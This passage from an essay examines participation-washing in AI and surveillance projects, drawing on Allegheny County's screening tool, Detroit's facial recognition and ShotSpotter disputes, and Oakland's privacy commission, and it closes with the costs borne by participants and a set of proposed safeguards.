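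Sloane and colleagues go further and doubt that companies can make genuinely just machine-learning products, given how they earn money. They support this with argument and examples but do not measure how often companies misuse the language of justice.

### What an observer could check

Participation-washing means presenting a project as participatory when those taking part had little or no influence on it. An organisation can do this with good intentions, so an observer should look at what it did:

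1. Did the organisation tell the public, a funder or a regulator that it had involved the community? A company that runs a survey and calls it a survey has not misled anyone.
2. Had it signed the contract or fixed the design before anyone spoke?
3. Did it publish what people asked for, including requests to stop, and reply to them?
4. Can it name a decision that came out differently because of them?

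A project fits the definition if its organisers claim participation but do badly on the other three questions. One bad answer is weaker evidence. For example, officials may have changed nothing because they listened carefully and disagreed, in which case there should be a reply.

### The legibility trap

It is hard to tell how an organisation replied to participants, because the organisation usually writes the record. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena examine 22 documents from three American cases: Allegheny County's family screening tool, facial recognition in Detroit, and Oakland's rules on police surveillance. Most are official texts such as contracts, ordinances and evaluations, but each case includes one document by a community group. They noted whose voice appeared in each document, which words described people's contributions, and what people had said elsewhere that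 the official text left out.

Researchers have found a pattern they call the "legibility trap". An agency has to show that it consulted people, so it keeps records. It chooses the categories for those records before it holds any meetings, and the objections that would restrict the agency most do not fit those categories.

Suppose 40 benefit claimants attend a meeting about a fraud model, and each makes one request. Twenty-two want the agency to stop using the model, ten want clearer letters and eight want better data security. The agency's form has boxes only for letters and security, so the agency records just 18 requests. It adopts 15 of them, then reports that 40 people attended and that it accepted 83% of recorded suggestions. Both figures are accurate, but the report omits what most attendees asked for.

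Something similar seems to have happened in Allegheny. According to the county's own evaluation, people at community meetings discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already had. Pandey and Saxena found no county document showing that officials had considered or rejected a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to a child. Families had raised this objection in a 2019 study that two of the tool's developers co-wrote, so people close to the project knew about it.

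### Detroit

Pandey and Saxena write that Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. They seem to be wrong about the council's approval, since the ACLU of Michigan and the local broadcaster WWJ, in *Detroit council OKs contract for controversial facial recognition software*, both report that the council approved $1 million for the technology that year.

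In September 2020, Detroit's city council considered a two-year, $220,000 contract to maintain the city's facial recognition software. According to WWJ, 32 people spoke, and the overwhelming majority opposed it. Protesters had driven to a council member's house that morning (Ikonomova, 2020, *Detroit facial recognition here to stay; City Council votes to extend contract*). Tawana Petty, a local organiser, told the council that Detroit was using racially biased software on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council approved the contract six to three. Council member James Tate, who voted for it, said that victims of crime wanted every available tool.

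The hearing may not have mattered much. The police had kept using the software after the previous contract ended in July, according to *Detroit council approves facial recognition contract extension* (2020), an article by the local news outlet BridgeDetroit. The article also cites another outlet's report that the city would have continued even if the council had voted no. If so, the council's vote could not have given most of the speakers what they were asking for.

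Pandey and Saxena argue that Tate's answer turned Petty's point about race and surveillance into one preference among several. That criticism is fair, but Detroit is about 80% Black, and crime victims there are an affected community too. Pandey and Saxena's source for the hearing is a news story by the radio station WDET, *Detroit City Council Approves Facial Recognition Contract Extension Despite Opposition* (2020). A reporter chose the quotations, so the story cannot show what the council's minutes included or omitted.

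Years of organising then led the council to unanimously pass the Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance in May 2021. Before a city department buys surveillance technology, it must publish a report on it at least 14 days before any public meeting on the purchase. The council must also decide that the benefits outweigh the costs. But the text published by the City of Detroit (2024) allows the use of unapproved technology in "exigent circumstances". According to BridgeDetroit's *Detroiters get oversight of surveillance technology but is it enough*, the ordinance does not define these circumstances. Petty had helped with an earlier draft but withdrew her support. She called the clause "a predictable slippery slope" and said she was "beyond exhausted".

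Pandey and Saxena take the clause to show that the trap works even in legislation, because the demand for a binding "no" became a rule the police could get around. Later events partly support this, although the first big dispute was about the timing of a required report, not the clause. In 2022 the police wanted to extend and expand ShotSpotter, a network of sensors that detects gunshots. The city posted the report the day after the council approved the extension. Residents sued, and a trial judge sided with the city.

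In October 2025 the Michigan Court of Appeals largely reversed that decision in *Eagan v City of Detroit* (opinion by Judge Swartzle, 2025). The court found that the city had repeatedly broken the 14-day rule. It rejected the city's argument that the ordinance did not apply because Detroit already had ShotSpotter, and confirmed that people living in the monitored areas could sue. But the residents lost their claim that the report was too thin.

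Although residents had proved that the city broke its own law on public input, the court did not cancel the contracts. It left the consequences to the lower court and wrote that it was "not at all clear there is any remedy" (BridgeDetroit, 2025). On 30 June 2026, the day the expansion contract was due to end, the council voted 5–4 to keep the ShotSpotter sensors for another nine months (Friel and Murphy, 2026, *Detroit City Council approves 9-month ShotSpotter extension after heated 5-4 vote*).

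Publishing a report on time would not have guaranteed an informed debate either. In 2023 the police voluntarily published a report on licence-plate readers, which explained that they could not use the cameras for traffic enforcement. But BridgeDetroit found that nearly every resident who spoke in support of the $5 million contract thought the cameras were needed to reduce speeding. A council could truthfully cite those residents as evidence of public support.

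### Oakland

Pandey and Saxena present Oakland as a partial escape from the trap. Organisers there had fought a planned surveillance centre, and in 2016 the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission, whose advice the council must consider before approving surveillance technology. Pandey and Saxena credit four features of this system: a legal power to refuse that exists before any particular proposal, an oversight body outside the police, a duty on the city to justify the technology, and yearly reviews.

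The commission, which had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, still had trouble getting information. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's office had not given it documents it had requested.

The wording of Oakland's ordinance cannot explain why Oakland would do better, because Detroit's ordinance contains much the same test of costs and benefits. Part of the case for Oakland is that its ordinance restricts what the council may do, whereas the county is the subject of the sentence about engagement in Allegheny's list of frequently asked questions. But restricting people is normal for a law and unusual for a list of questions. Oakland's council also only has to consider the commission's advice, so elected politicians hold the power to refuse. An independent commission that keeps asking for documents is a more plausible advantage, though three cases are too few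 to separate the effects of four features.

### What taking part can cost

Pandey and Saxena argue that asking people to speak and then not answering them is itself harmful, because it wears down their ability to take part in politics. Their main evidence is Petty's remark about exhaustion. The claim is plausible, but one remark cannot show how common or lasting the effect is, and Petty was still publicly criticising the ordinance in 2023.

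In *Getting Ourselves Together*, Pierre, Crooks and colleagues (2021) examine the downsides of their own earlier projects. They argue that researchers impose an "epistemic burden" when they ask marginalised people to explain and prove their own oppression. In 2014, after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, four of the researchers began collecting official data on killings by police in Los Angeles County. The data were poor. In 2015, for example, the newest figures in one FBI report were from 2012. The researchers invited the public to help interpret the data, and more than 50 people came.

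Local groups had already gone door to door collecting accounts of police violence. Two of the groups didn't want better police data because they wanted to abolish the institutions responsible, but the researchers kept focusing on official records. The project's name, "police officer-involved homicide", came from a phrase that Los Angeles police had coined and that obscures who killed whom. Pierre and colleagues now think they might have helped more by preserving the groups' own records, but admit that they never asked the groups about this.

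The researchers got publications, grants and better job prospects from the project, while the participants got an event on a university campus, a setting that at least one of them described as hostile. If 50 people each gave three hours, they gave 150 hours, or almost four weeks of full-time work.

In 2020 two student researchers interviewed an organiser from a youth group that had taken part. Families of people killed by police led the group's work on these deaths. They had persuaded California to open up police reports, and volunteers had copied the reports into a database. Academics and journalists used the database without crediting the group and often left out the names of the dead. The organiser said academics then won grants for such work, which "completely wiped away" what the families had done.

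This evidence comes from one event and one interview, and the researchers were judging their own conduct. It cannot show how often such failures happen. Few similar papers exist, but that does not show the failures are rare, because researchers have little reason to publish accounts of their own.

Research can also make people relive the worst events of their lives. Bereaved relatives may have to describe a death to one team after another, and annotators may have to read about violence like the violence they have experienced. Researchers can avoid some of this by reading existing accounts. The Los Angeles groups had put theirs online, so a new team could have read those first and asked families only about what was missing.

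Speaking up exposes some people to retaliation. A claimant who criticises a benefits agency at a public meeting may be talking to officials who control her income. Leaving out her name may not protect her if the report attributes her words to "a deaf mother of four" and the town has only one. People may therefore sensibly choose not to appear in a dataset at all.

Data can also be used for purposes that participants oppose. The Chicago residents who explained local tweets were helping a project meant to prevent violence, but a model that helps an outreach worker find a grieving teenager could also help the police find him. A community licence can forbid such uses, but somebody has to discover the breach and have the money to act on it.

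### When people want the system stopped

Refusal is the position that a system should not exist, or that a community should not help to build it. Many of the speakers in Detroit in 2020 took this position, and so did the two Los Angeles groups. Making facial recognition equally accurate for everyone would not satisfy people who object to the surveillance itself.

A project that takes the system as given cannot record this view, and its researchers may not notice that it is missing. In *Computational Social Science and Critical Studies of Education and Technology*, Eynon and Gillani (2025) look back at a study they carried out with others, which analysed more than 800,000 reviews of American schools by parents. The language of the reviews correlated with test scores, which reflect race and income, but not with how much pupils improved each year. Parents who rely on the reviews may therefore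 make choices that increase inequality.

That finding about fairness is useful, but the study assumed that parents should choose between schools, because such systems were spreading anyway. Eynon and Gillani acknowledge that this left the status quo largely unchallenged. A parent who wanted a good local school without having to choose one could hardly say so in a review.

Some members of a community may want a system that others refuse. The ACLU of Michigan opposes facial recognition but expresses sympathy for Detroiters who support the police camera programme because they feel unsafe. Both stopping and installing a system can override some residents' wishes. A fair process would ask residents before anyone signs a contract, include "do not use it" among the options, and report how many people chose each option. Birhane and colleagues suggest that abstaining can be a form of participation,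 so organisers should also record how many people declined to take part and, if they are willing to say, why.

If everyone who objects to a system refuses to participate, it may still go ahead, with nobody left to argue about the details. Petty would not endorse Detroit's ordinance, but said she understood those who still supported it, because "we are running out of options".

### Is limited participation better than none?

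Scotty Boman, who chaired a community advisory council in Detroit, thought police should need a warrant for surveillance, but he called the ordinance a "baby step in the right direction". Many people defend limited participation this way, and they are right when participation changes something. The ordinance narrowly meets that standard, because it gave residents a 14-day rule to enforce, and the city can no longer claim that older technology is automatically exempt.

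The 2020 hearing is much harder to defend. If the police were going to keep the software regardless of what people said, the hearing took up the speakers' time and gave the city a record of having heard them. Birhane and colleagues quote Arnstein's warning that such participation lets the powerful "claim that all sides were considered".

A losing hearing can still have useful side effects, because speakers meet each other and reporters write about them. Opposition to facial recognition did help to produce the ordinance. But organisers achieved that by campaigning for a new law, outside the usual consultation process. Detroit's guidelines on facial recognition came from a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested, and the ACLU, according to Boggs Center's *Being watchful*. (The Boggs Center was itself one of the plaintiffs in the ShotSpotter case.)

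Taking part in research should be compared with whatever else people could do with the same hours. For someone with no other way to be heard, a short consultation may be worth an evening even if it has only a small chance of success. A group preparing a lawsuit or a strike may do better to skip it, especially if the organisers could later cite the group's attendance as consent.

### Safeguards

Projects already use several safeguards, but the evidence that they work is thin.

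| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Unpaid work, and the exclusion of people who cannot afford to attend | Most of Tattle's contributors were satisfied with their pay. |
| Written agreement on data and credit | Unwelcome reuse, and researchers taking the credit | Te Hiku Media says people's trust in its guardianship helped it gather recordings. |
| Review of drafts | Misrepresentation | In one trial, changes suggested by the public made an information sheet much easier to understand. |
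| Right to stop | Work that continues over the community's objections | Te Hiku's specialists delayed a faulty speech recogniser. |
| Legal duty to inform and hear the public | Decisions made before people know about them | Detroit residents proved a breach in court, but the contracts stood. |

Only the information sheet had a controlled test, which measured whether readers understood the sheet but not whether it helped anyone avoid harm. None of these projects compared similar groups with and without pay, a written agreement or a right to stop.

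Pierre and colleagues want researchers to put payments for community organisations into their grant applications and to credit organisers by name, perhaps as co-authors. They also suggest training community groups to apply for grants themselves and letting them set the research agenda. These proposals are sensible, but Pierre and colleagues did not test them. Pay can also cause problems, since it may count as income for someone on benefits, and people who need the money may be slower to criticise whoever provides it.

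Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent when people's activity trains a model, let them opt out, and pay those who agree. They also propose a searchable database of failed design projects, especially ones where participation failed, which would help balance the published success stories.

Detroit's experience suggests that a safeguard should specify what happens when somebody ignores it. In 2023 Ramis Wadood, a lawyer at the ACLU of Michigan, complained that the ordinance did not do this, and two years later the appeals court was unsure whether it could offer any remedy. A research agreement could bar a team from publishing until the community has reviewed the draft, or require the team to delete interview recordings within 30 days if the community withdraws them.

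Once a team has trained a model on the recordings and released it, deleting the original files will not remove what the model learned from them. A right to stop is therefore most useful before training begins, and the agreement should require the team to ask permission again at that point.
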